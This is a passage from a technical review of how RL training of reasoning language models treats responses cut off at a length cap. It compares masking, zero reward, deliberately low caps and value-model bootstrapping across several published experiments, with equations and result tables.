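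The failure seen when cut-off responses are removed has since occurred with a different algorithm and task. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with PPO, which uses a value model's prediction as the baseline. They used 200 open-ended programming problems with graded rather than right-or-wrong scores, and capped responses at 32,768 tokens. Masking with PPO can leave cut-off responses out of the model's update only, or out of the value model's training as well.

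If cut-off responses score zero, a value model that trains on everything learns to predict pr, and one that trains only on finished responses learns to predict r. The choice is therefore the same as in GRPO, between keeping the cut-offs in the baseline and removing them. Zhou and colleagues derive the average update for each. With removal it is ∇r, the direction that raises finished accuracy and nothing else. With the cut-offs kept, it is

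$$\nabla r + (r - pr)\,\nabla \log p$$

Since p∇log p equals ∇p, multiplying by p gives a weight of r(1 − p) on ∇p, the same as for GRPO. These equations treat a whole response as one action, but a real value model makes a prediction at every token, so they hold only approximately.

When cut-off responses were removed, the mean score of finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100% and the overall score stayed low. Removal also led to more cut-offs and lower overall reward when Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics. The programming run that kept cut-offs in the baseline had the highest overall score of the three and generally few cut-offs, apart from a sudden spike near step 160.

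Surprisingly, the reward collapsed repeatedly in the run without masking. Zero reward creates the strongest push to finish, so it should have been the safest rule against cut-offs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapses to noise in the scores from which the value model learns. The gradient weights describe the average update and can't be used to predict whether a noisy run will stay stable.

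### From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens

Of these comparisons, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) covers the widest range of length caps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, in four stages with rising caps, and ran each stage with and without masking. Without masking, a cut-off response got a negative reward. If wrong answers got the same negative reward, this matches what this report calls zero reward.

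| Cap in tokens | Effect of masking on AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear gain |
| 16,000 | Smaller gain |
| 24,000 | Almost none |
| 32,000 | Loss |

At the start of the first stage, the cap cut off about 30% of responses. Liu and colleagues argue that negative rewards for so many unfinished responses add a lot of noise, and that the noise shrinks as the cap rises. They say training without masking helps in the last stage because it makes the model concise enough to fit its answers into 32,000 tokens.

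To check whether the masked model had simply run out of tokens, the researchers retested both final models with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The table includes two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although this training used only mathematics problems.

| Test | Masked, 32K | Not masked, 32K | Masked, 64K | Not masked, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
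| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The model trained without masking scores higher in all eight comparisons. Its lead shrinks on three of the four tests when the limit is longer, so part of the masked model's deficit came from running out of room. The result still goes against the advice of DeepCoder, an earlier coding project that recommended masking as a way to help models use 64,000 tokens.

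Most of the gaps are small next to the sampling error. Liu and colleagues averaged each AIME score over 64 attempts per problem and put the standard deviation of such an average at 0.7 points on AIME 2024. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 1.0, so the 1.2-point lead at 32,000 tokens is barely larger than that, and the 0.6-point lead at 64,000 is smaller. The gap on LiveCodeBench v6 looks more reliable, at 2.9 points in one test and 3.0 in the other. All eight comparisons go in the same direction, but they involve the same two models, so a training run that happened to go well would raise that model's score in every one.

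For averages over 32 attempts, they give a standard deviation of 1.2 points, or 1.7 for the difference between two such averages. If roughly the same holds for DAPO's model, the six-point gain from masking is well beyond sampling error, while the three-point gain from the penalty is a little under twice the standard deviation of a difference. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

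The design limits what the later stages can show. Each one started from the best model of the previous stage, which was the one trained with masking. The comparison at 32,000 tokens is therefore between continuing and dropping masking after three stages with it, and no model was trained without masking for all four stages.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a slightly later study from Alibaba and several universities, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and its base version on mathematics, with eight responses per problem and caps of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. They also found that the benefit of masking faded at higher caps, with a substantial gain at 8,000 tokens and a much smaller one at 20,000. They present the results as smoothed accuracy curves over six tests, and their published settings list a single random seed.

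The effects on length are harder to explain. With a cap of 20,000 tokens, models trained with masking wrote longer responses than those trained without it, as expected when cut-off responses aren't penalised. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba report that masking led to shorter responses, and suggest that masking under a low cap encourages concise responses. This explanation seems unlikely, because a masked response affects the update only through the baseline.

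A better explanation may be that the study's checker gave a reward of 1 to some cut-off responses, because weaker models sometimes reached the right answer and then kept writing until the cap stopped them. Training on a cut-off response with a positive advantage makes the model less likely to end its response at every point where it could have stopped. Removing this effect through masking would shorten responses. The checker's scoring also means that training without masking was not quite the same as giving every cut-off response zero reward. It doesn't explain why the effect on length reversed at 20,000 tokens.

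The Alibaba study also looked at what the cut-off responses contained. Its software searched backwards from the cut for repeated text and counted a response as a failure to stop if it found enough. Under the cap of 20,000 tokens, many of the cut-off responses were repetitive, whereas under the cap of 8,000 more of them were cut off during sensible reasoning. This agrees with the measurements of u under generous and tight caps. It would also explain why masking helps less when the cap is high, since masking a repetitive response doesn't protect any good reasoning from being penalised.

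In the instruction-trained model, the repetitive share of cut-off responses rose during training without masking. With masking, it fell and stayed low. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that masking may help models learn when to stop. But the share also falls when more sensible responses reach the cap. Suppose 50 of 100 cut-off responses are loops. If masking doesn't change the number of loops but lets another 100 sensible responses run too long, the repetitive share drops from 50% to 25%, even though the model is no better at stopping. Zero reward would raise the share if it discouraged long reasoning more easily than loops.

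Their recommended recipe for base models, Lite PPO, doesn't use masking. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO in their tests, but it also normalises advantages differently, so those results don't isolate the effect of masking.

### Partial masking, coding agents and search

Trainers can also mask some cut-off responses and penalise the rest. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on programming problems under a cap of about 8,000 tokens. Its rule masks a cut-off response, with a set probability, only if the response does not already contain a wrong answer and does not end in a loop. This division is sensible because a looping response would probably have earned zero even with more tokens, and masking is kept for responses that might still have turned out correct.

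The test for loops is crude, however. It checks whether the last 128 tokens match the 128 before them. If the software compares them token by token, the test catches a repeated passage of 32 or 64 tokens but misses one of 50. This is because 128 is not a multiple of 50, so the two blocks start at different points in the passage.

With every cut-off response masked, accuracy rose quickly to an early peak and then dropped. With fewer masked, it rose for longer and peaked higher. The conditional rule ended with better accuracy than either full masking or no masking, and its training was more stable. The paper shows these results as curves and reports no repeated runs.

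The finding that outputs grew about as fast with 30% masking as with full masking doesn't fit the predicted pushes. If a trainer masks a random fraction m of the cut-off responses and keeps all of them in the baseline, as this paper does, the weight on ∇p becomes

$$r\,(1 - m\,p)$$

When 80% of responses finish, masking 30% of the cut-off responses should leave 76% of the push to finish, and masking all of them should leave 20%. Lengths under 30% masking should therefore have grown at a rate closer to the rate without masking than to the rate with full masking. The conditional rule adds conditions to the random selection, but these only reduce the number of masked responses, which makes the mismatch worse.

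The full method also beat a version of DAPO without masking. On a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% against 35.9% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens in both training and testing, and 38.7% against 36.3% when the test limit was doubled. However, the full method also used a new way of choosing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the final scores don't separate the effects of the two changes.

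For software agents, the evidence is mixed. An earlier project, DeepSWE, recommended masking attempts that hit a limit on context, time or turns. When *SWE-Master* (2026) tried this on its own agent, the reward declined steadily until training collapsed. Its own reward design gave stable growth and longer attempts. The paper attributes the disagreement to different starting points. DeepSWE trained on simpler tasks with no preparatory stage, while the SWE-Master agent first learned from examples of long and varied tasks. No run tested that explanation directly. The comparison is also between two complete designs, so the collapse may not be due to masking alone.

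Zhou and colleagues provide the only comparison that covers three tasks: programming, mathematics and a search task in which the model looks up information over several turns before it answers. The table gives the best test score at any point in a single run. Masking here keeps the cut-off responses in the baseline.

| Task | Cap in tokens | PPO | PPO with masking | EasyPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
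| Open-ended programming (FrontierCS) | 32,768 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 8,192 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Search (average of seven tests) | 4,096 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

Masking helped on two tasks and hurt on the third, where the run eventually collapsed. Scores taken at a run's best point favour unstable runs, because they don't reflect any later collapse.

EasyPPO, the method the paper proposes, uses the same masking but trains the value model differently. It gives less weight to prompts whose scores vary a lot, and it splits each batch into four smaller updates so that an extreme response distorts fewer of the others. EasyPPO scored best on all three tasks and never collapsed. On mathematics, both the worst and the best results in the table therefore came from methods that used masking. Whether masking helped depended more on the quality of the baseline than on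 the masking itself.

### Why the results disagree

The fewer responses the cap cuts off, the less difference masking can make. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this. For a fixed baseline, the average update over finished responses differs from the average over all responses by at most an amount proportional to the share cut off. This result fits the near-tie at 24,000 tokens in the NVIDIA experiment and the small benefit at 20,000 in the Alibaba one. It doesn't explain the loss at 32,000 tokens, where even fewer responses should be cut off, unless the harder problems in the last stage had made responses much longer.

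The purpose of the cap better explains these results. The NVIDIA team tested every stage with a limit of 32,000 tokens. In the first stage, the training cap of 8,000 only saved compute. In the last stage, the training cap equalled the test limit, so zero was the true reward for a response that ran over. Masking should therefore help in the first stage and hurt in the last, and it did. When the test limit was 64,000 tokens, the last training cap again served partly to save compute, and the lead of the model trained without masking did shrink on most tests.

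However, would-be accuracy also falls as the cap rises, and in Chen's measurements on MATH-500 it dropped steeply between caps of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. A lower u makes zero a better guess even when the cap only saves compute, which predicts the same change from gain to loss. The NVIDIA experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each higher cap both came closer to the test limit and left fewer good responses unfinished. Training under a single cap with and without masking, then testing both models at several limits, could separate them.

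Two similar experiments conflict at 8,000 tokens. He and colleagues found no benefit from masking in a test with 32,000 tokens, while the NVIDIA team found a clear benefit with the same test limit and a model of the same size. The choice of problems may explain the difference. The NVIDIA team began with fairly simple questions, most of which the much larger DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, whereas He and colleagues added hard problems to their data and filtered out problems that the model always or never solved. A long attempt at a simple question would probably have ended correctly if it had not been cut off, so u would be close to r and masking would be nearly the right rule. On hard problems, u is likely to be further below r.

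The benefit in the NVIDIA experiment was also limited. After 1,200 steps of the first stage, apparently with masking, accuracy on AIME 2025 had fallen from 48.4% to 44.6%, so masking seems mostly to have reduced the damage from a low cap. Average length also fell during this stage, from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, so masking does not always make responses longer. Learning only from finished responses can shorten a model's responses when the correct finished ones are shorter than the wrong ones, as they often are.

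The DAPO result is harder to explain in the same way. Its base model began with an accuracy near zero on AIME 2024. On problems that hard, the pressure to finish created by giving cut-off responses zero reward would have been very weak early in training, so masking had little to remove. If the six-point gain is real, it must have come from later in training or from steadier updates. *DAPO* reports that masking stabilised training considerably, but stability can also vary from run to run.

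Only Zhou and colleagues checked how much results vary between runs. In their first programming comparison, which ran each of the three rules once, masking with the cut-offs kept in the baseline was the most stable. They later trained with that rule three times, starting from different value models, and two runs collapsed. None of the three EasyPPO runs did. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the runs without masking, so nobody knows whether training with zero reward would have collapsed more or less often.

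## Deliberately low caps, shorter responses and their cost

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they already have. Some trainers therefore deliberately set a low length cap and give every unfinished response zero reward, so that the model learns to finish sooner.

### Lowering the cap in steps

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained three reasoning models with GRPO on 2,470 competition problems. The reward was 1 if the checker found a correct answer within the token limit and 0 otherwise, and the prompt stated the limit. The limit was 4,000 tokens in the first round, 3,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third.

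Starting at 2,000 would waste much of the training. If a response has a 2% chance of finishing correctly, there is a 72% chance that all 16 responses to a prompt fail, and then the model learns nothing from that prompt. If an earlier round has raised the chance of finishing correctly to 30%, all 16 fail only 0.3% of the time.

The table shows results before training and after the third round, with 32,768 tokens allowed in every test. The averages cover four mathematics tests. DeepScaleR is the small DeepSeek model after further reinforcement learning, and QwQ is a much larger model.

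| Model | Average length | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 82.9% → 83.2% | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 88.5% → 86.9% | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 95.1% → 93.8% | 78.8% → 72.5% |

The size of the losses on AIME partly reflects how Hou and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep. They kept the version with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than 10% of the model's original accuracy on the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, the three models lost 8–9% of their original accuracy, just within that limit. A stricter rule would have given longer responses and smaller losses. QwQ's average response length on AIME could fall from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy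 dropped sharply at shorter lengths.

Lowering the limit in steps gave DeepScaleR an accuracy of 63.2%, compared with 61.7% when it was trained at 2,000 tokens from the start. Response lengths were similar. The stepwise version had three rounds of training instead of one, which may account for some of the difference. For QwQ, lowering the limit in steps did not improve accuracy.

After the training round with a 2,000-token limit, the small DeepSeek model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME, so it could write much longer responses to hard problems than training had rewarded.

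### Learning only from short correct responses

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward with a limit of 3,500 tokens and a simpler update, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model trains only on its own correct responses within the limit, then samples new ones and repeats.

This looks like masking, but there is no baseline to subtract, so the weight on ∇p is r, the same as under zero reward. The model can learn to write fewer cut-off responses without giving them a negative advantage, because making the short correct responses more likely makes other responses less likely.

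On five mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, length fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454 and accuracy from 73.3% to 72.8%. Each training step took about half the time and memory of a ThinkPrune step. A limit of 3,000 tokens slightly lowered accuracy, and 4,000 did no better than 3,500.

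Two variants that Zhao and colleagues tested failed. When they generated a large set of responses and trained on it before sampling again, length fell only modestly and accuracy dropped substantially. When they divided each response's gradient by its own length, as standard GRPO does, both length and accuracy fell to nearly zero after about 250 steps. This division gives each token of a short response more weight. In GRPO, it also strengthens the penalty on short wrong answers, which offsets the extra reward for short correct ones, but a method that learns only from correct responses has no such penalty.

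### Repairing the optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the loss of accuracy often blamed on low caps comes from the training algorithm, and that giving cut-off responses zero reward works well once the algorithm is fixed. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with ordinary GRPO and a cap of 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as its responses became shorter.

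Their first repair is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. Suppose one of 16 responses to a prompt finishes correctly. The group's standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a prompt on which half are correct, so dividing by it gives the first prompt about twice the weight. The update for that prompt then depends heavily on a single response, which may have been lucky. Using the batch's standard deviation removes this extra weight. In their experiment, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points above GRPO's at a similar length.

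The second repair loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The old limit affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Without the change, the model's responses became less and less varied.

The third repair discards prompts on which all 16 responses get the same score. Early in training, nearly half of all prompts had only zeros, mostly because every response hit the cap. Later, about 40% had only ones. When these prompts stayed in the batch, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on easy prompts. However, a prompt whose responses all score the same should have zero advantages and no direct effect on length, though it does take up space in the batch and leave fewer useful prompts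 for the update.

With all three repairs, the average length over five mathematics tests fell by about 70% and accuracy rose.

| Starting model | Average length | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| Nemotron 8B | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4% → 73.4% | 66.4% → 63.5% |

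The Nemotron model had a cap of 6,000 tokens and lost almost three points on AIME. The researchers blame the public training problems, which may be too easy for a model this strong. They recovered the loss by taking only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them down to 70%, and adding them to the original model. Average response length then rose to 3,237 tokens.

An independent experiment supports the claim that the algorithm matters. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with ordinary GRPO, apparently also under a cap of about 4,000 tokens. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 25.8%, whereas it rose by more than four points with the repaired algorithm.

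### Raising the cap again

Training can also start with a low cap to save compute before moving to full length. He et al. began with a cap of 8,000 tokens and gave cut-off responses zero reward. By the end of that stage, average response length on AIME 2024 had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy stayed similar when the test allowed 32,000 tokens. Length and accuracy both rose in later stages with higher caps.

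They also compared a run with a cap of 16,000 tokens throughout to one with a cap of 8,000 for the first 540 steps and 16,000 after that. Both ended at about 60% on AIME 2024, but the second saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

A low-cap stage even seemed to help in the AceReason-Nemotron experiment. Liu and colleagues varied the number of training steps at a cap of 8,000 tokens before raising the cap to 16,000. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025.

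| Steps at 8,000 tokens | Before the 16,000 stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| 1,600 | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| 2,300 | 46.8% | 54.8% |

They suggest that the low cap taught the model to reason compactly, which let it solve harder problems once it had more room. The gap of about five points is much larger than the sampling error. But the first stage also added at least 1,200 steps of training on mostly easy problems, and no run included those steps without the low cap. This stage apparently masked cut-off responses, so the result is little evidence about the effect of giving them zero reward.

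*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of large language models, gives the opposite advice. In its comparison, stages with shorter caps lowered accuracy, and training at 64,000 tokens could not reverse the drop. A run with a cap of 64,000 from the start did better. The comparison used a smaller experimental model that had already learned to write responses of up to 64,000 tokens, and the report attributes the drop to the model unlearning this ability.

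The starting models may explain the disagreement. GRPO can reinforce long reasoning only if the model still produces some of it. In He and colleagues' work, the starting model's responses averaged about 12,500 tokens on AIME, not far above the first cap, and 60% of its training responses already finished within that cap. A model that has learned to use 64,000 tokens can lose more of its long reasoning. If a low cap removes nearly all of its long responses, few will remain to reinforce when the cap is raised. The evidence on both sides is weak because each comparison appears to rest on one run per schedule.

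Two other projects with rising caps do little to settle this. *R-Horizon* (2025) followed the schedule of He and colleagues and found that responses grew much longer in the last stage, which had a cap of 32,000 tokens and lasted only 280 steps, but accuracy improved little. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) reports shorter responses than an earlier Skywork model at almost the same accuracy, but the two models differ in more than their caps.

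### The cost on hard problems

Most reports that responses can be shortened without losing accuracy compare a model with itself before training. Reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy, so a model that only keeps its old score may have missed a large gain. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 55.6% on AIME 2024 with a cap of 4,000 tokens and the repaired algorithm. The same model reached 69.8% when He and colleagues trained it with a cap that they raised in stages. They also used different training problems, so the cap may not account for the whole gap.

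*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison of ordinary GRPO, two low caps and two methods that adjust the penalty to the prompt, all after 800 steps of training.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Cap of 8,000 | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
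| Cap of 4,000 | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Bonus for shorter correct responses | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Group-relative rescaling | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Compared with the same training under a looser cap, the cap of 4,000 lowered the score by 8.5 points on the hard test and by less than one point on the easier one. The model was probably the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scores about 30% on AIME before training. If so, training under the low cap still seems to have raised the score by two or three points over the starting model.

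Other experiments also found larger losses on harder tests. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues repeated ThinkPrune on the small DeepSeek model, the model lost 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and 1.6 on an easier mathematics test. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of ThinkPrune and found a loss of 8.0 points on AIME 2025 and 0.3 on grade-school problems. Their own method lost 2.7 points on AIME 2025 but gained 5.4 on AIME 2024. Each year's AIME has so few problems that a result from a single year can be misleading.

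This split fits the measurements of how accurate cut-off responses would have been if allowed to finish. In those measurements, a tight cap hid the most reward on problems that the model could solve only with long responses.

### Longer is not always better

A cap can also remove reasoning that lowers accuracy overall. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes models trained with length penalties of different strengths, under a cap of 16,000 tokens that initially cut off fewer than 10% of responses. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. One model with 4 billion parameters did best on AIME 2024 when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, scoring 24.7%. The version trained without a penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. For a smaller model, however, the version without a penalty matched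 or slightly outperformed the best penalised one.

The most common answer among many responses to the same problem was correct on more and more problems as response length increased, even where the accuracy of single responses fell. As responses got longer, individual answers differed from the most common one more often. Answers also varied among the shortest responses, but that was because no answer had yet become dominant.

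The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. A medium length may be best for a single answer, but longer responses may work better for a majority vote. Shorter responses also let people generate more of them in the same time. Liu, Dong and colleagues generated 256 responses in 85 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to give shorter responses, while the original model took 93 seconds to generate one. At least one of the 256 was correct on 83% of AIME problems, but users need a way to recognise the correct answer to benefit from this.

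### Signs of premature answers

Hou and colleagues counted phrases per thousand tokens in responses before and after training. Hesitations such as "Wait" became much rarer, phrases that announce a check became slightly rarer, and phrases associated with calculation became slightly more common. The researchers acknowledge that skipping checks may reduce accuracy.

One example shows how shorter reasoning can leave room for a useful check. A woman walks four miles every third day, and the question is the smallest number of miles she can walk in February. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the original model used 453 to restate the problem and 991 to verify its first answer, 40, which is wrong. It ran out of tokens as it began to consider other starting days. After training, the model restated the problem in 166 tokens, tried a second starting day and reached the correct answer, 36, using fewer than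 1,400 tokens in total.

Much of the reduction in length comes from attempts that were failing anyway, and stopping sooner on a problem the model can't solve saves tokens without lowering accuracy. In the *DLER* experiment, the average number of reasoning steps on AIME fell from 736 to 131 in wrong responses and from 245 to 108 in correct ones.

Other results suggest that shortened models answer too early. QwQ lost more than six points on AIME even though its responses averaged only 7,631 tokens and the test allowed 32,768, so it was stopping on its own. Training with a low cap could cause this because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a finished solution, and the double-rollout study found that some short correct answers look like lucky guesses. None of these studies ran the more direct test of making a shortened model continue past its answer to see whether the answer improves.

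### Penalties that adapt

A fixed cap allows the same number of tokens for easy and hard problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead tried a cap of 2,000 tokens for problems that the model solves more than half the time and 4,000 for the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 10% shorter on average, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

LACONIC sets a budget B for the average length instead. A response of length L with task reward R scores

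$$R - \lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

The software raises the penalty weight λ when the average length of a batch is above the budget and lowers it, to zero if necessary, when the average is below. Responses within the budget are not penalized. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues also rewarded responses for being further below the budget, the model collapsed into producing extremely short ones.

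LACONIC still caps responses during training at about 4,000 tokens. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ at 0.5, a correct response of 3,000 tokens scores 0.75, a wrong one within the budget scores 0, and a cut-off one scores −0.5. LACONIC therefore penalizes cut-off responses whenever λ is above zero, which encourages the model to give short wrong answers to problems it cannot solve.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR averaged 50.3% over four tests with 2,462 tokens per response, compared with 49.7% and 2,819 for ThinkPrune. On AIME 2024 the two were nearly equal, at 34.8% and 35.0%. Halving the budget lowered accuracy by another 6.7 points on AIME but only 1.9 on the easier MATH test, so a tight average budget still reduces accuracy on hard problems.

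Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that depends on length relative to the group's average, ℓ̄:

$$R \cdot \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

If α is 1, a correct response of average length scores 0.5 and one twice as long scores 0.33. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so a short wrong answer earns no more than a long one. Hard problems have longer average responses, so the method allows more length for them. It had the best accuracy in the comparison on both tests, but its responses on AIME were more than twice as long as those from the cap of 4,000, so part of its lead may come from the extra length.

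Adapting a length reward to the group does not by itself prevent a loss of accuracy. An earlier method, which gives a bonus for shorter correct responses, also compares each response with others to the same prompt, but it cut accuracy on MATH-500 to 60.5%. When every response to an easy prompt is correct, the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by the standard deviation gives even a small bonus full weight. Li and colleagues limit the strength of their factor so that it does not outweigh the advantage of a typical good response.

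Neither of these penalties recovers the reward that a cap hides, because a cut-off response still gets a task reward of zero.

### When is brevity worth it?

Shorter responses are an intended effect of a low training cap when users face a similar limit or care about cost and delay. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tested models with limits of 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, their shortened models beat the originals, with a larger advantage at 4,000. If users will have 32,000 tokens and want the most accurate answer, the same shortening is a bias caused by the training cap.

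Whether to use a low cap depends on how many extra tokens one would accept for one more correct answer. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the 4,000-token cap saved 9,466 tokens per response on AIME and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, which is about 111,000 tokens saved per correct answer lost. On MATH-500, it saved about 620,000 tokens per correct answer lost, though this figure is rough because the gap in accuracy was only 0.7 points. Someone willing to use 300,000 extra tokens for one more correct answer would therefore choose the short model for the easier MATH-500 problems and the long one for AIME.

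## Ways to supply the missing reward

The scoring rules compared so far give every cut-off response the same score or leave it out. A trainer can also try to estimate the missing rewards, either by using a value model to predict how each response would have ended or by letting a random share of responses finish and giving those more weight. Other options are to give credit for the parts of a response that are already complete, or to arrange training so that every response reaches an answer.

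### Ended or merely stopped

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs met this problem before language models did. They call one attempt at a task an episode, and the value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. A value model learns by moving its estimate for each state towards a target. If a step earns reward r and leads to state s′, Pardo and colleagues set the target to

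$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode really ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out}\end{cases}$$

Here v̂ is the current estimate, and γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Using an estimate in place of future rewards is called bootstrapping. A common mistake is to also use the first line when time runs out, as if no reward could have followed.

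Their gridworld shows how treating a timeout as the end of the task can change the agent's choice. One goal is worth 50 points and another 20, each move subtracts a point, and an episode stops after three steps. One cell is one move from the small goal and four from the large one. If a timeout counts as the end, heading for the large goal from that cell has an estimated value of about 12, because a third of the updates along the way assume that nothing follows. The small goal is worth 19 after subtracting a point for the move, so the agent goes there. With bootstrapping, the estimate for the large goal is about 45, so the agent heads there instead, even though no training episode is long enough to reach it from that cell.

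Pardo and colleagues also trained simulated hopping and walking robots with PPO in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. Over ten runs of each method, bootstrapping at the time limit did significantly better than standard PPO. It also did much better on a task of pushing a cube to one target after another, with episodes of 50 steps in training and 1,000 in testing.

Standard software now makes the same distinction. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of training tasks that reports "termination" when an episode reaches a real end and "truncation" when time runs out. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two. In the paper's example, a racing car can drive recklessly at the end of the last lap if the race ends there, but not if the software stops the episode while the race continues.

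When the limit is real, the first line of the rule is correct, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent earns one point for jumping and then loses a point for every further step, so the best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best by never jumping. A language model could learn a fixed cap from the number of tokens it has written. If the cap varies, the prompt has to state it, as in ThinkPrune.

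### What a value model would have to know

A mathematics response is rewarded only at its end, and trainers usually set γ to 1, so the target at the cap is the value model's estimate of the chance that the response would have ended correctly. If the estimates are accurate, they average u over the cut-off responses, and the weight on ∇p becomes the ideal r − u. Separate estimates also teach the model to write better beginnings, because a promising response might get 0.8 and a hopeless one 0.1, instead of both getting u. The model still learns nothing about the text beyond the cap.

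Accurate estimates are harder to get for text than for robots. A hopping robot passes through similar positions at step 10 and step 300, so the early part of one episode shows what would follow the end of another. If the software stops every response at token 8,000, there is no data on what follows. If the value model trains with zero reward for the cut-off responses, bootstrapping only replaces that zero with an estimate close to zero. If it trains only on finished responses, its estimates are accurate only if the cut-off ones would have done equally well. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varied starting states so that the agent sees enough of the task. Getting enough coverage for text would require letting some responses run past the cap.

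In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2025) generate at most 8,000 tokens of each response per training step. New prompts replace responses that have ended, and the other responses continue in the next step, up to a total of 24,000 tokens. The model being trained learns from each token in the step that produced it, even if the response's outcome is still unknown. The value model trains only on responses that have ended, using their actual outcomes.

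One way to calculate advantages for an unfinished response is to assume that one more token would not change its value. Each token's advantage then depends on how the value model's estimate changes after it. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over a response cut off at 8,000 tokens. If λ, the setting that controls how far back credit reaches, were 1, the first token would get an advantage of +0.3. The method sets λ to 0.95, so a change 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size. Where generation stopped therefore hardly affects most tokens, but the update relies heavily on the value model's estimates reflecting where the reasoning improved. Since the estimates for the newest tokens may be noisy, the trainer can also leave those tokens out of the update.

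The method reached 62% on AIME 2024 from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 60% for VAPO (an earlier PPO-based system) and 50% for *DAPO*. It matched ordinary PPO with responses of up to 20,000 tokens in 60% less time. Final responses were also longer than under ordinary PPO, so stopping every 8,000 tokens did not train the model to write shorter responses. The method both estimates the missing rewards and resumes the responses, and no experiment tested the two separately. Testing a version that resumes responses but waits for the real reward before updating the model would show how much the estimates contribute.

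GRPO can't bootstrap this way because its only estimate of reward is the group mean, which is the same for every response to a prompt, whether the response is promising or stuck in a loop. Using the mean as the missing reward is the same as masking. To tell cut-off responses apart, GRPO needs another source of estimates, such as the sampled endings in double-rollout training.

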